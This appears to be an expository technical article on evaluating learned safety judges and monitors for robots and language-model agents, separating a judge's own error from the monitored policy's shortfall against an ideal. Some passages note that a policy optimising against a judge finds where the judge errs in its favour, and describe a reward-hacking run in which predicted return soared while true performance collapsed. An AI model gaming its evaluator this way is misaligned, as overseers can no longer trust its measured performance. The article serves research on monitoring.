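# Separating monitor error from policy weakness when grading learned safety judges

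## What a safety judge predicts, and the two answers it can be graded against

A learned safety judge is a model that scores how safe a situation is, or how sound a piece of work is, usually while there is still time to act on the score. Engineers attach these models to robots, simulated vehicles and language models that carry out long tasks with software tools. The score is a forecast, and it is hard to check because the right answer depends on who is acting. An icy corner is riskier for a reckless driver than for a careful one, so a single score for the corner may be right about one driver and badly wrong about the other.

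### States, policies and rollouts

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. At each step the agent is in a *state*, a full description of its situation. For a car that might be position and speed, while for a language model repairing a program it is the current files plus everything that has happened in the session. The agent picks an *action*, the world moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the cycle repeats. A *policy*, written π, is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. *Failure* is any event the designers want to avoid. In robotics it tends to mean harm, such as a collision or a dropped object. In work on language-model agents it often means only that the agent did not finish its task.

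A *value function* predicts what follows from each state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines two of them. The value of a policy, V_π(s), is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The optimal value, V*(s), is the total it can expect under the best possible policy. Policy evaluation finds V_π, and policy optimization finds V* or a policy that attains it. Both calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can come next. The difficulty in grading safety judges starts with how the two calculations treat actions. Policy evaluation averages over the actions π would take, whereas the calculation for V* takes the maximum over all available actions.

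When nobody can calculate a policy's value, an evaluator can estimate it with *rollouts*. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) describes starting a simulation in state s, taking a chosen action, and then letting π choose every later action until some horizon. The average over many rollouts approaches the true value for π, though slowly. If a policy fails 40% of the time from some state, 100 rollouts will typically give an estimate between 30% and 50%. Rollouts of π measure only how π performs, so running more of them does not show how a better policy would have done.

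### Safety judges in three fields

In reinforcement learning the judge is a *safety critic*, a value function that predicts failure instead of reward. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained critics for a simulated four-legged robot, a five-fingered hand and a navigation task. The only safety signal was a binary label for whether the robot had fallen or dropped the object. The critic learned from these labels to estimate the probability that the policy would later fail after taking a given action in a given state. The system barred the policy from any action whose estimate was above a threshold.

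A *reward model* scores another model's output, and developers use the scores as the reward when they train that other model. Most reward models grade chat answers by human preference, but some judge safety. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) had a language model steer a simulated car past obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. In one of their comparison systems, a second language model scored each steering answer by whether it would keep the car safe in the future, and they trained the driver to favour high-scoring answers. This driver reached its goal safely in 44.4% of runs. Another driver, trained on action labels from a controller with access to the simulator's true state, did so in 81.9%.

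A *language-model critic* reads text and writes a verdict. *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026) includes a simple one as a baseline. At every turn of a dialogue the critic reads the conversation so far, notes the evidence for eventual success and for eventual failure, and returns a number between 0 and 1 as the probability that the dialogue will fail. *PrefixGuard* (2026), which trains a monitor for language-model agents on records of past runs, compares its monitor to a cockpit alarm, as opposed to the black box that investigators open after the crash. (Process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning instead of only the final answer, are a close relative.)

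Many judges are paired with a *fallback policy*, which takes control when the judge's score crosses a threshold and is meant only to return the system to safety. This complicates the question of which policy the judge's forecast is about. In *Recovery RL* (2020), a task policy acts until the critic's risk estimate is too high, and then a recovery policy takes over. The critic estimates the risk of a violation if the two policies continue to be used together in this way.

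### The judge's estimate and its two possible targets

Three quantities are enough to describe the problem.

- The judge's estimate, F̂(s), is the failure probability that the judge reports for state s.
- The actual failure probability, F^π(s), is the chance that the policy in use fails if it continues from s.
- The ideal failure probability, F*(s), is the lowest chance of failure that any policy could achieve from s.

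F*(s) is the lowest value among the candidate policies, which include π, so F^π(s) is never below F*(s). The definitions also apply to a judge that scores actions instead of states. The action is taken first, and then either π or the safest policy chooses the later actions.

An evaluator can compare F̂ with F^π, the *on-policy reference*, or with F*, the *oracle reference*. A solver, a privileged controller or an expert's label can stand in for F*. The term "oracle reference" follows an existing usage for policies. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) uses "oracle-referenced evaluation" for scoring policies on problems with a known optimum, where the gap is zero for the optimal policy and never negative for any other. A judge's distance from the oracle is harder to interpret than a policy's because it can be positive or negative and mixes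 the monitor error, F̂ − F^π, with the policy gap, F^π − F*.

Much of the robotics literature uses margins instead of probabilities. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control theory method for finding the states from which a controller can still avoid failure. Its value for a policy is the worst constraint violation along the policy's path from s, and its optimal value is the minimum of this over all policies. A state is safe for the policy, or for the best policy, if the corresponding value is zero or less. In a deterministic world with a deterministic policy, F^π and F* are therefore always 0 or 1. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the opposite sign, so an ideal value below zero means that the system is "doomed to fail despite the best efforts".

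Designers have built judges for both targets. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted the failure probability of a particular policy, and they trained their critic on the behaviour of the policy that the critic itself constrains. They decided against training it on everything the agent had done since the start of training, because the agent behaves almost at random early on. In that data even a cautious action often precedes a reckless one, so the critic would learn that caution is dangerous. *FAITH* (2026) aims at the optimal value, under which an action is acceptable if some persistently safe course exists after it. A learned backup actor supplies the low-harm actions that this target requires. Because both the actor and the critic are approximate, *FAITH* describes the critic's output as a practical estimate and not a formal certificate.

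A safety judge can be trained to predict one quantity and graded against another. Li and colleagues train their critic to estimate the optimal value, then test it with rollouts of their own policy. The critic classifies a starting state as safe or unsafe, and the outcome of the policy's run determines whether that classification is scored as correct. This test makes sense if the critic and policy will be deployed together. But if the critic classifies a state as safe and the policy crashes where a better one would not have, the test counts this as the critic's error, even though the critic was correct about the quantity it was trained to estimate. The mismatch can go in either direction, so readers need to know both the training target and the grading reference to interpret a score.

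### One state and two judges

Suppose a warehouse robot with a tall load reaches the top of a wet ramp. The safest possible policy would creep down and lose the load 5% of the time. The installed policy takes the ramp at normal speed and loses it 40% of the time. Judge A estimates a 35% chance of losing the load, and Judge B estimates 10%. The table adds a third judge, C, which estimates 5%, the rate under the safest possible policy.

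| | Estimate, F̂ | Distance from the ideal, F* = 5% | Distance from the actual policy, F^π = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 35% | 30 points | 5 points |
| Judge B | 10% | 5 points | 30 points |
| Judge C | 5% | 0 points | 35 points |

Switching references exactly reverses the ranking of the judges. Judge C gets a perfect oracle score even though it understates the real risk by a factor of eight.

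Which judge the warehouse should buy depends on how it will use the estimate. If the manager wants to know how many loads will fall this month, A is nearly right and B is off by a factor of four. A is also the better choice for an alarm set at 20%, because it would stop the robot, whereas B would let it continue and two loads in five would fall. If the manager is deciding whether to rebuild the ramp or retrain the robot, B's estimate is more useful because it shows that the ramp is not very dangerous. Of the 40 percentage points of failure, 35 are *avoidable failure*, meaning that a better policy would have stayed safe from the same state. This can't be worked out from A's estimate alone. If an alarm hands the robot to a fallback policy, the manager also needs to know the fallback's failure probability from the moment it takes over, because an alarm is of little use if it comes too late for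 the fallback to prevent the failure.

Pandya and colleagues found something like Judge B in practice. Their guardrail, ReGuard, joins a monitor to a recovery policy. They compared the monitor's verdicts on whether safety was still possible with those of a privileged monitor that reads the simulator's true state, and the two agreed almost perfectly, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, both explained below) of 0.99. They also compared its verdicts on individual actions with whether ReGuard's own recovery policy then kept the car safe. The monitor passed 99% of the actions from which recovery succeeded, but caught only 56% of those from which recovery failed. They attribute this to the monitor overestimating the recovery policy's ability to recover. The two checks use different scores on different items, so the difference between them does not cleanly measure the policy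 gap. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a judge that has learned roughly what is possible, paired with a recovery policy that cannot always achieve it.

### Three things people call the ideal

F* is defined by the safest possible policy, which ignores the task. Such a policy would often just stop, but stopping is not always safe. Pandya and colleagues point out that an agent causes a crash if it refuses to steer a fast car heading for an obstacle. What counts as "safest possible" depends on what the policy can observe and how accurate the world model is. The privileged monitor in the driving experiment reads the true state, whereas the language model gets a text description. If the text leaves something out, some of the gap between them comes from missing information, which greater skill could not make up for. Cao and Bansal tested the effect of an inaccurate world model by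 training safety values inside a learned simulation of a small car, then adding a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Existing safety filters of this type, whose judges were still estimating F* for the training conditions, intervened too late, and the car hit the obstacle.

A different ideal is the best policy that meets a safety limit. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines the optimal policy as the one with the highest task reward among all policies whose probability of failure is at most some limit χ. If χ is 10% and taking more risk brings more reward, this policy will tend to fail close to 10% of the time. It will usually fail more often than the safest policy, so a judge that predicted its failures perfectly would look too pessimistic against F*. The limit also applies to an average over starting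 states. Li and colleagues object to formulations of this kind because individual runs can break the constraint while the average satisfies it. The failure probability from one particular state, which a judge has to estimate, could be far above χ.

For most tasks that language models do, no one can compute either of these policies, so evaluators use a human expert or a stronger model instead. If an expert takes over from state s many times and fails in 8% of the attempts, then F*(s) is at most 8%, within sampling error, because the safest policy does at least as well as the expert. A label from an expert who doesn't take over gives no such bound and can be wrong in either direction. It may also be unclear whose chances of recovery the label describes. A reviewer who marks a half-finished program as recoverable might mean that the reviewer could fix it or that the agent that wrote it could.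 Even a privileged controller only approximates the safest policy. The one in the driving experiment failed in 13.2% of its runs, and a perfect controller might have avoided some of those failures.

### How evaluators score a judge

Most published scores come from a few measures. In each, the evaluator has a set of cases labeled "failed" or "safe", and the judge raises an alarm when its estimate is above a threshold.

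- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.
- Recall is the share of failing cases in which the judge raises an alarm.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases in which it raises one.
- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random failing case gets a higher score than a random safe one. It needs no threshold; 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.
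- Calibration is agreement between estimates and frequencies. Among the cases that a calibrated judge puts at 30%, about 30% fail.

These definitions treat failure as the "positive" class, but Li and colleagues treat safety as positive. Their precision is therefore the share of states labeled safe that really are safe, and their false-safe rate is the share that are not. They read both together with coverage, the share of all states that the critic labels safe, because a critic can achieve a low false-safe rate by labeling almost no states safe.

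AUROC is popular partly because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) used it to grade several critics against the known safe states of two textbook control problems, because one critic's results changed with the threshold. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it cannot detect when every estimate is too low by a factor of eight.

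It can also reward a judge for recognizing hard tasks, even if the judge can't tell which attempts are going badly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that never looks at a run could assign a failure probability of 0.1 to every attempt at the easy task and 0.9 to every attempt at the hard one. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on 18 (which count half) and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task its AUROC is 0.50, because it gives every attempt at that task the same score.

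Calibration does test the size of the estimates, but always relative to some policy. If developers replace the agent with a better one, a calibrated judge stops being calibrated even though it hasn't changed. Many safety critics are not designed to be calibrated. Bharadhwaj and colleagues deliberately make theirs overestimate the probability of failure so that the agent explores more cautiously. Srinivasan and colleagues' critic discounts distant failures, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a certain failure ten steps away gets a value of about 0.35. *EigenSafe* (2025) argues more broadly that critics from control theory often depend on a particular risk measure and do not track the probability of staying safe.

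All five measures compare the judge's alarms with a set of correct labels, which depend on the reference used. Imagine 100 states in a deterministic world. The actual policy fails from 40 of them, and the safest policy would fail from only 5 of those 40. A judge raises alarms on 38 of the 40 states, including all 5 from which even the safest policy would fail. Under the on-policy reference, its precision is 100%, its recall is 95% and its false-alarm rate is zero. Under the oracle reference, 33 of the same alarms are false, so precision drops to 13%, recall rises to 100% and the false-alarm rate rises to 35%. Switching to the oracle reference can make a correct alarm false but can't make a false alarm correct, because the actual policy also fails from every state where the safest policy would fail. For a fixed set of alarms, the switch can therefore lower a judge's precision but never raise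 it.

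## The mathematics of splitting a judge's error from the policy's shortfall

The two warehouse judges swapped places because of one line of algebra. Take the distance between a judge's estimate and the ideal failure probability, subtract the actual failure probability, and add it back:

F̂(s) − F*(s) = [F̂(s) − F^π(s)] + [F^π(s) − F*(s)]

An evaluator who uses the oracle reference sees only the left side of the equation, which equals the monitor error plus the policy gap. The equation is exact for every state, judge and policy because the two copies of F^π(s) cancel. On the wet ramp, in percentage points, it gives 30 = −5 + 35 for Judge A and 5 = −30 + 35 for Judge B.

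*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), a paper on training language models by reinforcement learning, uses the same device to explain why a policy falls short. It starts from the difference in reward between a comparison policy and the current one, then adds and subtracts the critic's estimate. Part of the difference is visible in the critic's scores, and further training can reduce it. The rest comes from the critic's error about the current policy and is at most twice the bound on that error.

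Published work uses "critic error" for both the left side of the equation and the monitor error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) models a learned critic as the optimal value plus an error, which it divides into an average bias and a fluctuation between training runs. Under that definition, a critic that perfectly predicted a mediocre policy's value would still be biased, however many training runs were averaged. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) measures a value function's error against the true value of the policy being evaluated, so the same critic would have no error.

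### When the policy gap can be negative

The policy gap cannot be negative if F* is the minimum over a set of candidate policies that includes the installed one. This guarantee can fail if a solver searches only a simplified set of actions, because the installed policy may then not be among the candidates.

Other kinds of ideal also may not give a lower limit on the installed policy's failure rate. An ideal that maximises reward within a 10% failure limit may use its whole allowance in some state, while a cautious installed policy might fail only 4% of the time from there. The policy gap is then −6 points, and a judge that correctly reports 4% gets an oracle error of −6 points despite making no mistake. Similarly, an expert who takes over and fails in 8% of attempts does not give a lower limit if the agent fails in 5%.

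A trained agent can be called an "oracle" and still be beaten. Opryshko and colleagues compared their method with an Oracle agent that learned from the true reward, which their own agent never saw. The two finished at about the same level, but their agent reached strong performance sooner in three small grid-based tasks. An evaluator who treated the Oracle as the ideal partway through training on those tasks would have found a negative gap.

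### Squared errors and cancellation

Evaluators often average squared errors over many states, so that overestimates in some states don't offset underestimates in others. Squaring the identity produces a third term:

(F̂ − F*)² = (F̂ − F^π)² + (F^π − F*)² + 2(F̂ − F^π)(F^π − F*)

The table applies this to the wet ramp, where F* is 0.05 and F^π is 0.40. It also includes two judges for comparison, one that estimates the robot's risk exactly and one that overestimates it by 5 points.

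| Judge's estimate | Squared oracle error | Squared monitor error | Squared policy gap | Cross term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 (Judge A) | 0.09 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 | −0.035 |
| 0.10 (Judge B) | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0.1225 | −0.21 |
| 0.40 (exact) | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.1225 | 0 |
| 0.45 (too high) | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.1225 | +0.035 |

Because the policy gap is never negative, the cross term has the same sign as the monitor error. A judge that underestimates the robot's risk therefore gets a deduction, and Judge B's is large enough to cancel almost all of the other terms. The judge that is exactly right about the robot scores worse than A and far worse than B. The judges at 0.35 and 0.45 are equally wrong about the robot, but the one at 0.35 gets the better oracle score because it underestimates the risk. A designer could keep improving the oracle score by lowering the estimate from the correct 0.40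 to 0.05.

Averaging over states does not remove the cross term. Its average is zero if the monitor error averages zero and is uncorrelated with the policy gap, but there is little reason to expect either. A judge that has learned F* perfectly has a monitor error equal to minus the policy gap in every state, so the two cancel completely.

Random noise in rollout outcomes behaves much better. Suppose the evaluator runs the robot once from the ramp and records Y = 1 if it loses the load and Y = 0 otherwise. The expected squared difference between estimate and outcome is

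E[(F̂ − Y)²] = (F̂ − F^π)² + F^π(1 − F^π)

The cross term is zero because the outcome's average deviation from F^π is zero. Judge A's expected squared error is therefore 0.0025 + 0.24 = 0.2425, and Judge B's is 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.33. The noise adds the same 0.24 to both, so with enough states, the judge that better forecasts the robot has the lower average error.

### Alarms in 1,000 states

The same accounting works for judges that output only an alarm or no alarm. An example is a deterministic world with 1,000 starting states, where a given policy either always fails from a state or never does.

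| Outcome from the state | States | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installed policy survives | 700 | 20 | 680 |
| The installed policy fails but the safest would survive | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Every policy fails | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 270 | 730 |

Under the on-policy reference, 300 states count as failures. Under the oracle reference only the 100 doomed states do.

| Measure | On-policy reference | Oracle reference |
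|---|---|---|
| Precision | 250 of 270 (93%) | 90 of 270 (33%) |
| Recall | 250 of 300 (83%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| False-alarm rate | 20 of 700 (3%) | 180 of 900 (20%) |
| Wrong verdicts | 70 | 190 |

Of the 180 alarms that the oracle column counts as false, 160 came before a real failure of the installed policy that a better policy would have avoided. Without this breakdown, a reader would conclude from the oracle column that two alarms in three are useless. The column also wrongly counts the judge's silence before 40 avoidable failures as correct. The squared identity reproduces the total because every error here is 0 or 1 in size. The 70 wrong verdicts about the policy, plus 200 states with a policy gap, minus 2 × 40 for the silent cases, make 190.

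Suppose a second judge raises alarms only on the same 90 doomed states. Its oracle precision is 100% and its oracle recall is 90%. Anyone choosing by the oracle column would replace the original judge with this one, even though it misses 210 of the 300 failures that will actually happen.

The mixture also affects scores in the opposite arrangement, where rollouts of the actual policy grade a critic of the ideal value, as in the false-safe rate that Li and colleagues report. The judge in the table passes 730 states and the policy fails from 50 of them, so the false-safe rate is 6.8%. Only 10 of those 50 states are doomed. If the judge's task was to recognise states from which safety is still possible, only those 10 are its errors, which makes its false-safe rate 1.4%. The other 40 failures are due to the policy.

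### What oracle labels leave undetermined

An evaluator who knows F̂(s) and F*(s) exactly for every state still cannot work out the monitor error, because neither quantity depends on what the installed policy does.

A simple construction shows that the evaluator's data cannot separate monitor error from the policy gap. Take the safest available policy and the most dangerous one, which for most tasks fails with probability close to 1. A third policy tosses a weighted coin at s and then follows one or the other to the end. Changing the weight can give this third policy any failure probability between F*(s) and 1. All of these policies fit the evaluator's data equally well, since the data contain no information about the policy. For Judge B on the ramp, the monitor error could be anywhere from −90 to +5 points and the policy gap anywhere from 0 to 95. Collecting more oracle labels does not narrow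 these ranges.

The ranges are just as wide for alarms. By the oracle labels, the judge raised alarms on 90 of the 100 doomed states and 180 of the other 900. If the installed policy can fail from any combination of those 900, the judge's on-policy precision could be anywhere from 33% to 100%, and its recall anywhere from 11% to 96%.

Oracle labels do put a ceiling on the monitor error, which cannot exceed the oracle error because the policy gap is at least zero. A judge that reports 3% on the ramp is 2 points below the ideal, so it must underestimate the risk of every possible policy by at least 2 points. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) proves a similar ordering for rewards. It compares one deliberately optimistic value estimate with the optimal safe value, and with the value of a version of the current policy in which optimal actions replace any unsafe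 ones. The estimate is never farther from the optimal value than from the modified policy's value. An optimistic judge's underestimate of risk therefore never looks larger when measured against the oracle than when measured against the policy.

On-policy labels, by contrast, determine the monitor error but not the policy gap, because F*(s) could be anywhere from 0 to F^π(s).

### Running the policy from the same states

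The missing measurement is a set of rollouts of the installed policy from the states that already have oracle labels. The average outcome from each state estimates F^π(s). The monitor error is the judge's estimate minus F^π(s), and the policy gap is F^π(s) minus F*(s). If the estimate of F^π(s) is 5 points too high, the monitor error will look 5 points too low and the policy gap 5 points too high, so noise in that estimate can change how the total is split between judge and policy without changing the total.

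One rollout per state is enough to estimate simple averages over many states, and two are enough for the average squared monitor error. If the two rollouts are independent and have outcomes Y₁ and Y₂, the expected value of (F̂ − Y₁)(F̂ − Y₂) is exactly (F̂ − F^π)², without the extra 0.24 that comes from squaring the error against a single outcome. These estimates assume that the oracle labels are correct. Noisy labels from experts or models need a statistical correction first.

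Wen, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Critic More*, built the on-policy half of this measurement into a training system. They trained a small language model to write olympiad proofs, with a critic that reads a partial proof and predicts the final score. To check the critic on a problem, the system cuts an earlier attempt at a random point, lets the current policy finish it several times, and compares the average score with the prediction. It relies on the critic only when three conditions hold:

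- the average error over all problems in the last five training steps is below a threshold;
- the latest error on this problem is below a stricter threshold;
- the policy has solved this problem at least once.

Training runs without this check stopped improving early. The critic is also given a known correct solution when one exists, which lowered its error. But the target is the score the current policy will get, so the measurement doesn't indicate how well a better prover would have done from the same half-finished proof.

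Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, use both references for different quantities. Their controller chooses insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients using the predicted near-term risk of each possible dose. They bound the distance between the controller's action values and those of a safe oracle that knows the full history and the true risk. The bound adds three errors: information lost by looking only at recent history, a mismatch between two safety penalties, and the error of the risk predictor. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound multiplies the first error by 100 and each of the others by 10.

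They then compared predicted risk with the risk realised under their own controller. The average absolute error was 0.0055, and the two fell on the same side of the alarm threshold in 98% of steps. This is strong evidence that the risk predictor is accurate, although, as they note, the realised risk comes from the controller's own risk formula and not from an independent clinical standard. The comparison tests only one of the three errors in the bound, so a controller could pass it and still be far from the oracle because its short history window leaves out a meal.

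### Judges trained on an older policy

A judge usually learns from records of past behaviour, and the policy may have changed since. Writing F^old for the failure probability of the policy that produced the records, the identity gains a third term:

F̂ − F* = (F̂ − F^old) + (F^old − F^π) + (F^π − F*)

Suppose the warehouse trained a judge on an earlier robot that lost 60% of its loads on the wet ramp, and the judge reports 58%. The current robot loses 40%. In percentage points, the decomposition is 53 = −2 + 20 + 35. The judge overstates the current risk by 18 points because of the 20-point stale-policy term, even though it fits its training data almost perfectly. Training on data from the current robot would therefore help, but using a larger network would not. If the current robot had lost more loads than the old one, the stale-policy term would have been negative and the judge would have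 understated the risk. An evaluator who has kept the old policy can measure this term directly by running both policies from the same states.

In reinforcement learning, the policy often changes while the critic is still learning. Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) study this problem for PPO in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*. PPO is a widely used training algorithm that updates a policy and a critic together. Each policy update changes both the value the critic should predict and the states it will encounter. They measure how far the critic lags behind by the squared distance between its parameters and the best parameters for the current policy, and prove that this distance shrinks during training if the step sizes follow a suitable schedule. The proof assumes, among other things, that some setting of the critic's parameters represents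 the policy's value exactly. They say their guarantees do not cover unrestricted neural networks.

Developers can reduce staleness by discarding old data sooner, but this can make estimates noisier. *Policy as Data* (2026) explains this tradeoff for a method that reuses stored experience, where keeping a longer window of data can bias estimates toward older policies.

Another remedy is to rely less on the critic and more on what the current policy does. The evaluator that Opryshko and colleagues built runs a policy for n steps, adds up the rewards predicted by a reward model, and uses a value function for everything after that. If the reward model is wrong by at most ε_R per step and the value function by at most ε_Q, the total error is at most

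(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) · ε_R + γⁿ · ε_Q

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, ten steps give 6.5ε_R + 0.35ε_Q, compared with ε_Q alone for no steps. Longer runs tighten the bound whenever ε_Q is more than ten times ε_R. They expect this to be the usual case, because the value function never trained on the policies it has to score.

The target for a judge of F* stays the same when the policy changes. But the data still come from a changing policy and may contain few examples of the careful behaviour that F* describes. Li and colleagues call learning an accurate safety critic from such data an open challenge.

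### Judges that change the policy

So far the judge has only observed the policy. Once an alarm can stop the robot, the failure probability also depends on the judge. Suppose the alarm is set at 20% and switches control to a fallback policy that loses the load 8% of the time. Judge A's estimate of 35% triggers the alarm, so the combined system fails in 8% of runs. Graded against those runs, A's estimate is 27 points too high, although it was only 5 points below the original policy's failure rate of 40%. Judge B never triggers the alarm, so its reference is still 40%.

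The evaluator can therefore use either of two on-policy references. Rollouts with the alarm disconnected test how well the judge forecasts the unassisted policy's failures, while rollouts with the alarm connected measure the risk of the whole system. Both are legitimate, but averaging them together will make a judge look worse the more failures it prevents.

During training, the evaluator's errors can also affect the policy. Opryshko and colleagues use an evaluator to decide which experiences an agent may learn from, to prevent reward hacking, where an agent raises its measured reward while doing worse at the intended task. For each suspicious experience, the system trains one copy of the agent with it and one without it, then scores both. It keeps the experience if including it does not lower the score. If every score is within ε of the truth, a kept experience can make true performance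 worse by at most 2ε, since one score may be ε too high and the other ε too low. They expect the real loss to be smaller because the same frozen networks score both copies from the same starting states, so an error that raises both scores equally does not affect the decision.

One variant removed the evaluator's veto and let the agent learn from the predictions of a fixed reward model. This worked as well as training on the true reward in five of seven tasks. But in one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the predicted return rose far above anything achievable while true performance collapsed. A policy that optimises against a judge tends to find the states where the judge's error favours it most, so the judge's error after training can be much higher than the error measured beforehand.

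Under some conditions the coupling helps the evaluator. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) gives a standard lemma for a policy chosen because its estimated value is nearly optimal. In terms of failure probabilities, the chosen policy's estimated risk is at most slightly higher than that of any other policy, including the safest one, and each estimate is within some error of the true risk. The policy gap is therefore at most the evaluation errors for the chosen and safest policies plus the amount by which the chosen policy fell short of the estimated best. Accurate evaluation of both policies would thus guarantee a small gap. In practice the evaluator can run only the chosen policy, so the error for the unknown safest one remains unmeasured.

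A more accurate judge does not always train a safer policy. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) replaced learned values with exact ones in a method that gives more weight to promising individual actions in a fixed dataset. The exact values never did better. On all five tasks with a speed limit, the learned value produced a safe policy, while at least one version with exact values broke the limit. On two of these tasks, the cost reached 235 and 169 against a budget of 20. The paper attributes the problem to the weighting of individual actions. It also finds that the learned value's error was useful because it spread the signal from rare violations to neighbouring states.

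### The best policy available with limited information

The policy gap is itself a mixture of poor execution and missing information. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTSE*, separate the two for language-model agents that keep written notes from past tasks. Some notes record facts about the environment and others record procedures. The oracle in their analysis observes the true hidden condition of the environment, whereas the agent has only a representation of it, written φ here. They insert the best policy that uses φ, written π_φ, between the agent and the oracle. With R for average loss,

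R(π) − R* = [R(π) − R(π_φ)] + [R(π_φ) − R*]

They call the first bracket execution regret and the second representation regret. Execution regret cannot be negative, because π_φ is the best policy of its kind. Representation regret cannot be negative either, provided the oracle can ignore its extra information and copy π_φ. Better execution can't reduce representation regret. For example, if two equally likely hidden conditions look identical to a policy but require incompatible actions, the policy can't succeed more than half the time.

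Suppose that across all its ramps, wet and dry, the robot loses 30% of loads, the best policy using its camera would lose 12%, and a policy that could also sense moisture would lose 4%. Of the 26 avoidable percentage points, 18 come from execution, which a new controller could address, and 8 come from missing information, which requires a new sensor. The best camera-based policy is guaranteed to do at least as well as the installed one only on average. It might do worse on a particular wet ramp because it has to compromise between surfaces that look the same.

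On a benchmark of business tasks, Pei and colleagues' agent scored 0.26 with both kinds of notes, 0.24 with procedures only, 0.19 with facts only and 0.09 with neither. They describe these results as consistent with the decomposition but not as a direct verification of it. The experiments don't measure the two regrets. That would require finding the best policy for a given set of notes, which nobody can do for a language model on open-ended work.

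An evaluator can put a judge in the place of the representation and ask how safe the system could be with that judge's alarms. In the 1,000-state example, if the safest policy takes over at every alarm, it prevents the 160 avoidable failures that the judge flagged, and failures drop from 300 to 140. With perfect alarms they would drop to 100. Of the 200 states in the policy gap, a better fallback could remove 160 with the existing judge, and the other 40 require a better judge. This measures the judge's error in failures instead of percentage points. It ignores unnecessary alarms, so a judge that stopped the robot in every state would appear to have no error.

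### The case for each reference

The best argument for the oracle reference is that F* depends only on the world and the definition of failure, so a laboratory can compute the labels once and use them to compare judges for years, even as policies change. The labels also show whether a rescue was still possible when the alarm came, which on-policy rollouts cannot do. If a policy fails from every state, a judge that always predicts failure is perfect on-policy, but an operator can't use it to decide which situations are worth intervening in. Accuracy about F* can also support a guarantee. Li and colleagues show that if their critic is always within ε of the ideal safety margin, moving its threshold by ε ensures that every state it passes has some safe course of action. They don't establish such an ε for their own critic, and the guarantee doesn't cover whether the policy will take that course.

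The on-policy reference, F^π, measures the risk that people near the robot actually face, which F* can greatly understate. If the safest policy never fails, a judge that never raises an alarm gets a perfect oracle score however many accidents happen. F^π is also easier to estimate because it requires only rollouts of a policy the evaluator already has, and the evaluator can calculate the sampling error.

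Its drawbacks are mostly practical. Rollouts from dangerous states can cause the harm they are meant to measure, so they usually have to be run in simulation. The results also go out of date when the policy changes. Wen and colleagues address this by still running a quarter of their "ready" problems to the end, which gives up part of the computation the critic was meant to save. This is worthwhile for a judge about to be deployed with a known policy and fallback, because an oracle score alone does not show how large the actual risk is.

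## Experiments where the ideal policy can be computed

In a few test worlds, an evaluator can calculate F*(s) for every state instead of estimating it. A small change to the same calculation gives F^π(s), so the evaluator can compute both the monitor error and the policy gap without sampling noise. These worlds usually have only a handful of state variables, and most published experiments replace part of the exact calculation with a learned component.

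### Working backward from failure

The usual method is dynamic programming, which starts from states whose outcome is settled and works backward. Suppose a forklift at the top of a slope skids 30% of the time if it drives down fast and 10% of the time if it drives down slowly. Once it skids, it tips over 50% of the time if it brakes and 20% of the time if it steers into the skid. The ideal failure probability in a skid is 20%. At the top of the slope, the ideal failure probability F* is the lower of 30% × 20% = 6% and 10% × 20% = 2%, so F* is 2%. An installed policy that drives fast and brakes in a skid has F^π = 30% × 50% = 15%. If the forklift can return to earlier states, the evaluator repeats the backward calculation until the values stop changing.

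Hamilton–Jacobi reachability does the same for systems with continuous positions and speeds. It needs a margin h(s), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative once the system has failed. The value V(s) is the closest the system will ever come to failure if the controller does its best to stay away. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, give the equation that this value satisfies in discrete time, where f(s, a) is the next state:

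V(s) = min{ h(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

The closest approach happens either now or later, and the controller can influence it only if it happens later. If a car is 8 metres from an obstacle and its three steering choices lead to states with values of −1, 1 and 2, then V(s) is 2, and the car can get past with 2 metres to spare.

A solver stores V at the points of a grid and repeatedly updates every value. The standard test case is the Dubins car, which moves at constant speed and can only steer, so its state is two coordinates and a heading. With 100 grid points per variable, its grid has a million points. Six variables would need a trillion, and ten would need 10²⁰. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about five continuous variables.

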